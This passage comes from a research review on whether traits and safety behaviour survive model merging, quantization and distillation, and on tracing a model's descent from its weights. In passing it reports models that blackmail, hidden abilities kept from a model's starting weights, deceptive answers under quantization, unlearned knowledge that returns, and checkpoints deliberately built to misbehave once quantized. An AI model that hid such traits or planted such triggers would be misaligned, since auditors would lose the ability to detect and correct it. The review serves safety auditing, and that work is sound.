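Size therefore seems to matter, at least for DARE-TIES, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Half of the grading change may be too little to produce grades, whatever the other parent is. Merging the grading specialist with the original Gemma would test this, since that merge halves the grading change without adding refusal training. Choudhary and colleagues propose a different test, rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging. Their results so far come from one pair of specialists in one small model.

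### Can measurements predict a collapse?

Many merging methods, including TIES, assume that merges fail because the parents' weight changes conflict. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether conflict predicts failure in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. For each of several base models, they fine-tuned eight specialists, one per language task, and merged them.

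Merging reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Averaging eight specialists made from Qwen2.5-14B lowered accuracy at recognising positive and negative film reviews only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When specialists made from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model were merged, the models produced by all five merging methods scored exactly 63.2% at recognising duplicate questions, which suggests that they gave the same answer almost every time.

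How much performance merging lost depended much more on the task than on the merging method. The differences between methods weren't statistically significant overall, although DARE did clearly worse than the others in several models. Merging publicly available LoRA specialists caused similar losses. In about two thirds of 25 groups of eight specialists, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%.

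Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 possible pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, such as the share of weights that had moved in opposite directions in the two parents. None correlated significantly with the losses under any merging method. This makes weight conflict a poor warning sign, though 28 pairs is too small a sample to prove that conflict is irrelevant.

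Cao and colleagues used a measure that worked better, the distance between the two parent models' last-layer values on the same texts. It correlated significantly with the losses for every merging method except DARE.

There is a simple geometric reason to expect some connection. If two parents' internal values for a text are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no merged model can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both. Its squared distance from at least one parent is therefore at least

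$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

That holds for every merging method, but we can't tell from it how much a given distance harms the answers, because two models can give the same answer with quite different internal values.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, went further and intervened inside merged models. Suppose some internal value is 10 in the base model, 12 after adding task vector A, and 13 after adding task vector B. If the two effects simply add up, the value is 15 in the merged model. Any difference from 15 is interference, which Zhu calls the cross-term:

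$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0.$$

Here $h_0$ is the base model's value, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the values with one task vector, and $h_{AB}$ is the merged model's. Zhu subtracted the cross-term from collapsed Qwen2.5 merges of two sizes while they ran, which repaired almost none of the damage. The smaller model's score on code stayed exactly the same when Zhu removed the cross-term near the output, and the larger model recovered at most 4% of its loss. In these merges, the damage must have come from the sum of the two task vectors' separate effects.

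Zhu also tested a common way of measuring interference from a model's outputs. When every merging method was compared against the same reference, this measure gave nearly the same score to methods that performed very differently. Measures of how far the internal values had moved ranked the methods correctly at both model sizes. This supports Cao and colleagues' result with better evidence than a correlation, although all of Zhu's task vectors came from rank-16 LoRA training.

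Another weakness of the output measure is that it divides the interference by the total effect of the task vectors, so anything that increases the total effect makes the interference look smaller. When Zhu put code questions into a standard instruction template, the measured interference nearly disappeared from merges of two specialists, but the absolute amount did not shrink. With six specialists, the same template made the measured interference larger. Testing with only one prompt format could therefore give a misleading result.

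No measurement yet seems to predict how well models will merge across all methods. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) finds that a property that helps with one merging method can hurt with another. It finds gradient alignment more consistently useful. Gradient alignment is how much the parents' training objectives push the weights in the same direction.

### Traits that one parent has and traits that all have

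Linear averaging should preserve traits that all the parent models share. Suppose a weight change $v$ produces some trait. The average of $N$ parents contains $v$ if all of them have made this change, but only $v/N$ if just one has. Anything in the base model that no parent changed also stays the same.

The main early test is *Fuse to Forget* by Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023). They fine-tuned six copies of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each copy also learned a different shortcut based on made-up tokens inserted into the reviews. In the simplest shortcut, the presence of a particular token revealed the answer.

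The average of the six models lost the shortcuts almost completely, and it classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the original six did. A single model trained on all six data sets together still used most of the shortcuts, so merging specialized models is not equivalent to training one model on all their data. In another experiment, two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Their average kept the shared shortcut with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the other two.

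Memorised text followed the same pattern. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, with 1,000 articles common to all three. They measured memorisation with a score that is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and falls as memorisation increases. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model made by averaging the three scored 0.24 on the shared articles but about 0.66 on those that only one of the three had seen.

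BERT and GPT-2 are very small by current standards, but a recent result on facts is consistent with the findings from those models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an unusual set-up in which training writes new facts into a model through changes too small to alter its released file. Two copies learned different facts and could recall 94.4% of them before merging. Recall fell to 20.5% after averaging and 25.6% with TIES. It was 47.3% when the merge kept the larger of the two changes at each weight, and 86.6% with a method designed for this set-up.

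But merging doesn't always remove a trait that only one model has. Only one of Choudhary and colleagues' specialists had learned to refuse jailbreaks, yet the merged models still refused more than 80% of them. One possible reason is the size of that specialist's task vector. Another is that the original Gemma almost never graded harm correctly but already refused 28.7% of jailbreaks, so the refusal training only had to strengthen an existing tendency.

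The second explanation fits *Will it Merge?* (2026), which finds that a fine-tuned change survives merging better when the base model already had some knowledge of its subject. The paper also finds that survival depends mostly on the change itself, not on what else goes into the merge. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who use the distance between parent models as their predictor. But the tasks that collapsed in their experiments, such as WNLI, were distant from nearly all the others, so models fine-tuned on them would do badly in almost any merge.

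For the imaginary Fern family, the simple prediction is that Fern's reckless medical advice in long conversations would persist in any average of its descendants, as long as none of them had unlearned it. A merge of Fern-Owl with Fern-Sums, an arithmetic model, would keep more than half of Fern-Owl's liking for owls, because Fern-Sums picked up some of the same preference from Fern-Owl's solutions. Rounding the merged model's weights could change that.

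### Safety behaviour after a merge

Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, so their base models lack much of this behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges chat models with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test of toxic writing fell toward its level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The averaging argument predicts this, because both parents have the knowledge but only one has the safety training.

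The same reasoning suggests a way to restore safety. Fine-tuning a chat model for a special purpose often weakens its refusals, but the original model still has them. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the two versions reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that combining the task vectors of medical and financial models with one from safety training makes these models much safer, with little or no loss of expertise.

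Hammoud and colleagues (2024), cited by Choudhary and colleagues, found that one misaligned parent can also compromise the safety of a merge with well-behaved models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that a merge can be unsafe even when each of its parents tests as safe. Developers therefore need to test the merged model itself.

### Does the mechanism survive?

Two models that average well do not necessarily work the same way inside. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) argues that if two models have no low-loss straight path between them, even after reordering their hidden units, they use different mechanisms. It explicitly allows for models that have such a path but still use different mechanisms. Song and Zheng draw roughly the reverse implication from the paper, that models which average well must work the same way.

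Suppose $x_1$ describes the shape of an animal in a photo and $x_2$ describes the background, and the two always agree in the test photos. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. Their average outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which is also right for every test photo, so there is no loss barrier. The models differ only on photos where the shape and background disagree, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

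Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if both keep their predictions when the same features of the input change. To create a known difference, the researchers added small boxes to images, in positions that gave away the right label, and trained image classifiers that learned to rely on the boxes. They could connect these classifiers to others trained without boxes by a curved low-loss path, but not by a straight one.

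They then tried to remove the reliance on boxes by fine-tuning on 2,500 images without any. In one case, where 80% of the original training images had contained a box, the gently fine-tuned classifier correctly classified 69.9% of images without boxes. When the box and the image indicated different labels, it still chose the box's label 90.9% of the time. The fine-tuned model was connected to its parent by a straight path of low loss and had kept its parent's mechanism, although relying on boxes didn't help with the new training data.

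There is little evidence about mechanisms in merged language models. Sigrist and Waldis (2025) point out in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* that most studies report only test scores. They merged a Qwen2.5 chat model with related models specialised in maths and code, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information from the models' last layers.

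The merged models mostly scored between their parents on ordinary benchmarks, but probes could often read more information about word and sentence structure from their internal activations than from either parent's. Benchmark scores and probe results were only weakly related. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce its answers.

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to testing a mechanism. For each Gemma specialist, they searched for a minimal set of attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer) needed for its task. The grading specialist needed 76 of the model's 104 heads. Between 49% and 65% of these were still necessary in the merged models, yet those models graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. Other sets of heads might have worked equally well, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, finding the same heads active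 in a parent and a merged model would not show that they serve the same function in both.

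## What quantization keeps and what it changes

Each weight in a quantized model is a rounded copy of a weight in its one parent model, so developers tend to treat the two as the same model and check little more than average scores before releasing the smaller one. Those averages can barely change even when individual answers, refusals and learned preferences do.

### Rounding weights to a grid

The quantizer, the program that does the rounding, has 16 grid values to work with at 4 bits, 256 at 8 bits and only 4 at 2 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a common rule that sets the step between these values from the number of bits, $N$, and the largest weight in a group:

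$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. One unusually large weight increases the step for its whole group, so practical formats keep groups small, often 64 or 128 weights.

Suppose the step is 0.1 and fine-tuning raises each of five weights by 0.02:

| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Both values rounded | Change that remains |
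|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Rounding erases four of the changes and enlarges the fifth, but the total is still 0.1. In general, if weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change $\delta$ smaller than the step $s$ carries a weight across a rounding boundary with probability $\delta/s$. When it does, the rounded weight moves by $s$. The average change is still $\delta$, but the changes to individual weights have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\delta(s-\delta)}$, which in this example is 0.04, twice $\delta$.

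Rounding can preserve a fine-tuning change on average across billions of weights while adding noise much larger than the change itself. The effect on a trait depends on the particular noise that rounding adds.

### Rounding activations

A developer quantizes weights once, before anyone uses the model. Activations, the values each layer computes from the text, differ from token to token, so the software has to round them while the model runs.

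Outliers make activations hard to quantize. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) studies a 4-bit scheme in which the basic step between levels is a seventh of the largest value at that token. If four activations are 0.3, −0.6, 0.9 and 14, the step is 2 and the first three all round to zero. At the input to one matrix in each layer, 93% to 98% of real activations rounded to zero, and these held 19% to 31% of the signal's energy (the sum of the squared values).

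The usual remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding and undo the rotation afterwards. One rotation turns the four values above into 7.3, −6.1, −7.6 and 7.0, none of which rounds to zero. With a full rotation, the values rounded to zero at that input accounted for only about 0.5% of the energy.

Developers mostly judge a quantized model by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared different ways of rounding the same model and found that, in 33 of 34 comparisons, the version with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions it had to answer from memory.

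Perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the loss, though. In the best 4-bit versions of four models, it rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on those questions fell by 10% to 23%. The models lost rare facts most often. After quantization, each model got wrong 43% to 51% of the questions that only it had answered correctly before. Three models got wrong 6% to 9% of the questions that all four had answered correctly, and the smallest got wrong 19%.

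In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers also replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same power. Perplexity was almost the same (8.94 with noise, 8.84 with rounding), but the model lost 506 of its 777 correct answers instead of 227. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, where rare facts seldom matter. A readiness to blackmail seldom matters there either, so perplexity is probably just as poor at detecting changes in such traits.

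### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

Most models remain usable when quantized to 4 bits, but ordinary methods usually make them unusable at 2 bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, argue that the errors at 4 bits and the breakdown at 2 bits are different kinds of failure. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 7,777 simple facts that it recalled correctly at full precision. The 4-bit version got 2,116 of them wrong, and 2-bit versions recalled practically none.

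When the 4-bit model failed, the right answer was usually still among its top few candidates. Zhou and colleagues converted each layer's activations into token probabilities and found that the right answer still gained probability in the later layers, but less than it should have. They then copied full-precision activations into an early layer at the last token of the subject's name, such as "France" in a sentence about its capital. This largely restored the answer, so the later layers could still work with accurate activations. They call this kind of failure signal degradation.

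The 2-bit model showed computation collapse. The right answer did not emerge at any layer, and copying in good activations at the same place had no effect. More than 30% of the values that switch hidden units on or off had the wrong sign. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with the other thirty at full precision, cut accuracy to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model had kept.

The 4-bit and 2-bit failures also respond differently to repair. Zhou and colleagues kept the most sensitive parts of four 4-bit models at higher precision and amplified the output of the layer where each model was most confident. This recovered 64% to 81% of the lost facts. However, they chose the amplification separately for each model. The figures also exclude facts that the 4-bit models already got right, which the repair might have damaged. Neither a similar use of higher precision nor a low-rank correction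 to the weights repaired the 2-bit models.

A small average number of bits doesn't make collapse inevitable, however. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, leave roughly 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits, choosing those with the highest score

$$|w| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \cdot |Q(w) - w|.$$

A weight gets a high score if it is large, strongly affects the loss $L$, and would change a lot when rounded. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 66.5% at full precision and 26.8% with an ordinary 2-bit method, barely better than guessing. Protecting the selected weights raised the result to 49.2% at an average of 2.1 bits. Xiao and colleagues chose those weights using sample questions from the same test, so the protection may work less well on other tasks.

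### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of quantizing chat models on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Quantization turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options. The numbers are close because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at 4 bits, 5.0% of the right answers to MMLU questions changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

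A hypothetical model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If quantization changes 6% of its right answers, it loses 36. If quantization also changes 18% of its 400 wrong answers, or 72, and half of those become right, it gains 36. The losses and gains cancel, so accuracy stays at 60% even though 72 answers have flipped between right and wrong, 36 in each direction.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, offers a way to estimate such changes from the models' probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are the original and compressed models' probabilities for the next token, their total variation is

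$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the most likely token changed at roughly 4% of positions. Reports usually give the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but the share of changed tokens at a given divergence varied about fourfold between models and texts. Neither measure shows whether the changed tokens matter.

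Refusals can flip in the same way. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines the stored activations that let a model refer back to earlier text without recomputing it. Rounding these to 4 bits only lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the model now answered 20.2% of the requests it had refused before, about 23 of 114. Since the overall rate fell so little, it must also have refused about 16 requests that it had answered before.

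### Refusal and truthfulness

Many flips cancel out, so *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) looked for changes in the overall rate. At 4 bits, the results differed across three small chat models. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, when given the first few words of a compliant reply. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

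Kaya tested whether rounding error affects refusal only through its size by building models with weights $W + aE$, where $W$ is the original and $E$ is its 4-bit rounding error. An ordinary 4-bit model has $a = 1$. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to $a$, and at $a = -1$ the estimated effect reversed, though not significantly for either model on its own. Shuffled errors and random noise of the same size had effects that averaged close to zero.

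The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular rounding error. Another 4-bit method, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. With only half of the actual rounding error, Llama was 5.8 points less compliant, although its predictions of ordinary text had hardly worsened. At 8 bits, no refusal rate changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, although the verdict on the reply changed for 3% to 10% of prompts.

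The internal mechanism of refusal may survive quantization. Chhabra and Khalili report in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the activation direction behind refusal keeps its characteristics in quantized models but changes in models pruned by deleting some of their weights. Kaya found that rounding moved both affected models the expected way along this direction. But it moved some other versions about as far without changing how often they refused, so position along this direction is a weak predictor of behaviour.

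*Quantized but Deceptive?*, by Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), describes a similar gap for truthfulness. Probes could still separate true from false statements inside quantized models, but the models gave false answers when prompts encouraged deception. Results were stable with honest and neutral prompts, so a test that used only those would miss the problem.

All these models changed by accident, but a developer can also deliberately build a checkpoint that behaves differently once somebody quantizes it.

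### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to suppress selected knowledge while preserving everything else. On average, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

One experiment used unlearning to try to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from the model. Its score for how closely it could continue passages from the books fell from 99.8 to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 before quantization and 13.6 at 4 bits, so rounding alone does not produce such text. The unlearned model's weights must still have contained the knowledge, as Lee and colleagues found for suppressed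 Korean.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned knowledge to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning uses very small training steps to protect the rest of the model, so at 4 bits most weights still round to the same values as before unlearning. At 8 bits the grid is 16 times finer, so many more of the changes survive rounding. On a second data set of news articles, several of the unlearned models scored almost the same as the original model when both were quantized to 4 bits, which fits this explanation.

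This explanation may be incomplete. In the five-weight example, the one weight that crossed a boundary made up for the four that didn't, so even very small changes can survive on average. If unlearning depends on many small changes working together, the scatter that rounding adds could also undo it.

Larger training steps, limited to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge, made unlearning more durable. With one method, the model's 4-bit score for continuing the novels fell from 66.0 to 0.0. But the model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2.

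The same could happen to an unwanted trait. If Fern's makers trained away its reckless medical advice with very small weight changes, a 4-bit copy might start giving that advice again.

### A subliminal preference after rounding

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (November 2026), Masud and Shefa directly tested whether a subliminally learned trait survives quantization. They trained two Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from a teacher with a strong preference for pandas, and two controls on lists from a neutral teacher. For comparison, they trained two more students on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the first pair.

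They then quantized all six models. HQQ and NF4 are both common 4-bit methods, and here both worked on groups of 64 weights. The table gives the average probability of "panda" as the favourite animal, with both students' results in each cell:

| Format | Controls (average) | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| 8-bit HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
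| 4-bit HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

The subliminal preference survived in every format, but its strength at 4 bits depended on the method. Measured against the controls, HQQ raised the preference to about 1.3 times its original strength and NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

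The preference's strength depended on where the errors fell. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength, while the controls changed much less. Fern-Mix-4bit could likewise have a much stronger or much weaker preference for owls than Fern-Mix.

Masud and Shefa also report that both methods preserved over 99% of the fine-tuning change. If $d$ is that change before rounding and $d_Q$ is the difference between the quantized student and the quantized original, their measure is

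$$\frac{d_Q \cdot d}{d \cdot d}.$$

This measures only the part of $d_Q$ that points along $d$. Random scatter in billions of other directions adds almost nothing to the product, so the five-weight example would lead us to expect a value near 1. Such a value does not show that $d_Q$ and $d$ are nearly the same, because $d_Q$ could still contain a lot of added noise.

The students' activations are more informative. The direction that training had added at layer 14 kept more than 93% of its strength, both under 4-bit HQQ quantization and under random noise of the same size, although the noise weakened the preference by 1 to 22 percentage points. A detector that read this direction would therefore give similar results for models that behave quite differently. The researchers did not measure the direction's strength under NF4, where behaviour changed most.

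The students trained on numbers may have been more sensitive because their preference was subliminal, or just because they trained for longer. They took 342 steps, while the students trained on panda text took nine. Masud and Shefa acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. They also tested only one model and one animal, so their results can't show how often a subliminal trait grows or shrinks at 4 bits.

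### Do internal features survive?

Researchers often study a model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active mainly on text about cats. If quantizing the model changes its features, an explanation of the original may no longer fit the quantized copy.

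Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features survive quantization in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan used autoencoders trained on the full-precision models and left them unchanged. Duan then compared each feature's activity in the original and quantized models, token by token on the same text, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

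| Bits | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Duan also measured Gemma's perplexity with more preceding text available for each prediction. At 6 bits, this perplexity improved by 3.45%, although only 51.3% of the active features had survived.

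That improvement is weak evidence because Gemma was already predicting badly. Its full-precision perplexity was 46.4 in this check and 458.5 in the main experiment, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on text from the same collection. Something in the set-up evidently hampered the model, and rounding might then improve its predictions for reasons that don't apply in normal use. Pythia showed no such improvement.

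The survival rates also depend on how survival is measured. At 6 bits, 80.1% of Pythia's features would count as surviving at a threshold of 0.8, but only 44.4% at 0.95. At an earlier layer, nearly all passed the 0.9 threshold. In Gemma at 6 bits, no active feature's correlation fell below 0.5, so the features had become less exact but had not vanished. Duan's quantizer used one step size for each row of weights, which is cruder than the grouped 4-bit formats developers commonly use.

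Strong features held up best. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features in the quarter with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest. Deleting small weights damaged mostly the same features as rounding, which suggests weak features are vulnerable to almost any disturbance.

Leaving the autoencoder unchanged is the right choice for testing whether an existing detector will still work on the quantized model, but it is less suitable for testing whether the model still computes the same thing. A slight shift in how the model represents cats could make the autoencoder's results wrong, even if later layers still used the information as before.

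Training a new autoencoder on the quantized model wouldn't settle this, because two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features just because they started from different random values. A better test would strengthen the same feature in both models and compare how their answers change. Duan proposes causal tests of this kind as the next step.

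## What a finding about one model says about its relatives

Nobody can closely examine every model derived from a popular base. A tempting shortcut is to audit a few base models thoroughly and carry the results over to everything made from them. For any one derived model, this argument rests on three premises:

1. The derived model descends from the audited one.
2. The operations between them preserved the mechanism behind the finding.
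3. The audit measured that mechanism, and not only the model's behaviour on the audit's own tests.

The argument is more useful when an audit finds a fault than when it finds none. If auditors find that Fern gives reckless medical advice late in long conversations, the makers of its descendants have a reason to run the same test, even if every premise is shaky. Applying a clean result to the descendants also requires assuming that nothing after the audit added a fault, and distillation, merging and quantization can each add one.

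### Weights from one model, traits from another

Quantization fits the premise about descent well, because a quantized model has exactly one parent. A merged model has several, so an audit of one parent covers only part of its ancestry. An ordinary family tree can't represent distillation, because a student starts with one model's weights and can acquire traits from another.

Auditing only a student's base model or only its teacher can miss traits that the student has. Whether Google DeepMind's students blackmailed depended on which model had written their training answers, so an audit of their base model could not have predicted it. Lee and colleagues' student kept a hidden ability in Korean from its starting weights, which an audit of its teacher would have missed.

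A model's family tree should include its teachers as well as the models its weights came from. Models that paraphrase or select training data can also change a student's traits (Tang and Yen; Aden-Ali and colleagues), so a useful record would name every model that wrote, rewrote or selected the data.

### What each operation does to a finding

| Operation | Tends to preserve | Tends to weaken or lose | Can add |
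|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a copy of the teacher's base | Traits and hidden abilities of the base | Habits that the teacher's answers contradict | The teacher's traits, even from unrelated data |
| Distillation into a different base | Traits and hidden abilities of the student's own base | Habits that the teacher's answers contradict | Broad habits that show across many of the teacher's answers |
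| Distillation into random weights | What the teacher displays | Abilities that the teacher has stopped displaying | Unclear |
| Merging models with a shared base | Traits that all parents share | Traits of one parent, especially one with a small weight change | One parent's faults, or unsafe behaviour that no parent showed |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Average behaviour and most internal features | Individual answers that were close calls | New errors or refusals on close calls |
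| Quantization to 4 bits | Average scores and common knowledge | Rare facts, exact internal features, some learned preferences | Knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, or a stronger form of a preference |

These are tendencies, and much of the evidence for them comes from small models and a handful of traits. The uncertainty also compounds with each operation. Fern-Mix-4bit is three operations away from Fern by way of Fern-Owl. If each operation independently had a 90% chance of preserving a trait, the trait would have a 73% chance of surviving all three.

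### What the audit measured

Most audits measure behaviour, so their results apply to the kinds of input the auditors tried. Suppose Fern gives no reckless answers in 300 short medical conversations. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of this result. The result makes a rate much above 1% unlikely in short medical conversations, but it doesn't cover long ones, in Fern or in any descendant.

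Testers can use a mechanism found in one model to decide what to test in its relatives. If auditors learned that Fern becomes reckless once a safety instruction is far back in the text, they could write conversations that put every descendant in that situation. They still couldn't assume that the descendants behave as Fern does. Masud and Shefa's 4-bit models and Choudhary and colleagues' merged models behaved differently from their parents even where parts of the mechanism seemed intact. Finding part of a mechanism in a relative is therefore a good reason to test the behaviour again, but not enough to predict the result.

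### Testing descent from weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, so auditors often have to establish descent themselves. A similarity score alone does little to establish descent. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. The correlation was meaningful only when compared with those of unrelated pairs, which typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

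Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate how likely a match would be by chance. Their test uses the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units, which comes from the random start and which ordinary training leaves in place:

1. For one layer, they pair each hidden unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, so that the total similarity of the weights is as high as possible.
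2. They check whether the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
3. They convert the agreement into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well, and combine the p-values from all layers.

If the models started from separate random weights, their hidden units are equally likely to match up in any order, whatever data their makers used. Ten units would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The p-value is exact if at least one model was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard optimizers do.

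The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, some below the smallest number the computer could represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2. In a separate check, the researchers correctly classed two OLMo models as unrelated when they had the same training data but different random starting weights.

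Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle this. Each hidden unit in these models combines two values, computed with separate sets of weights, and a shuffle must reorder both sets in the same way to preserve the outputs. The second test matches the two models' units once by each value and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works for models of different sizes, and it traced every layer of Llama 3.2-3B to a specific layer of Llama 3.1-8B. Its result isn't guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one across 141 unrelated pairs.

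Neither test is designed to detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. That definition is sensible for investigating stolen weights, but it excludes models related only through distillation, which can also inherit traits.

### Reading a merge recipe from weights

To make checks quick, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights instead of the whole file. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare any two models of the same shape. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main benchmark and flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs as related. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the benchmark is small.

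The same samples can show what went into a merge. If $x_0$ holds the base model's sampled weights, $x_i$ those of parent $i$ and $y$ those of the merged model, then

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0),$$

and the tool finds the shares $\beta_i$ that fit best. Take Fern-Mix. Its first weight differs from Fern's by 0.04, while Fern-Owl's differs by 0.06 and Fern-Sums's by 0.02. Many pairs of shares would fit that. Say that at a second weight the differences are 0.01, −0.02 and 0.04. Now only one answer fits both, half of each parent. For Monarch-7B, a real merge of three models, the tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

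The tester first has to guess which models might be the parents. When the list included a grandparent instead of the true parent, the tool assigned shares that reflected distant ancestry, not how the model was actually made.

A quantized model's parent is still easy to identify from its weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent's weights and 0.003 with an unrelated model's. But at 4 bits or fewer, the weight-comparison tool can't reliably tell a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned model, because both differ from the parent by about the same small amount. This matters for an audit because fine-tuning may have given the model a new trait.

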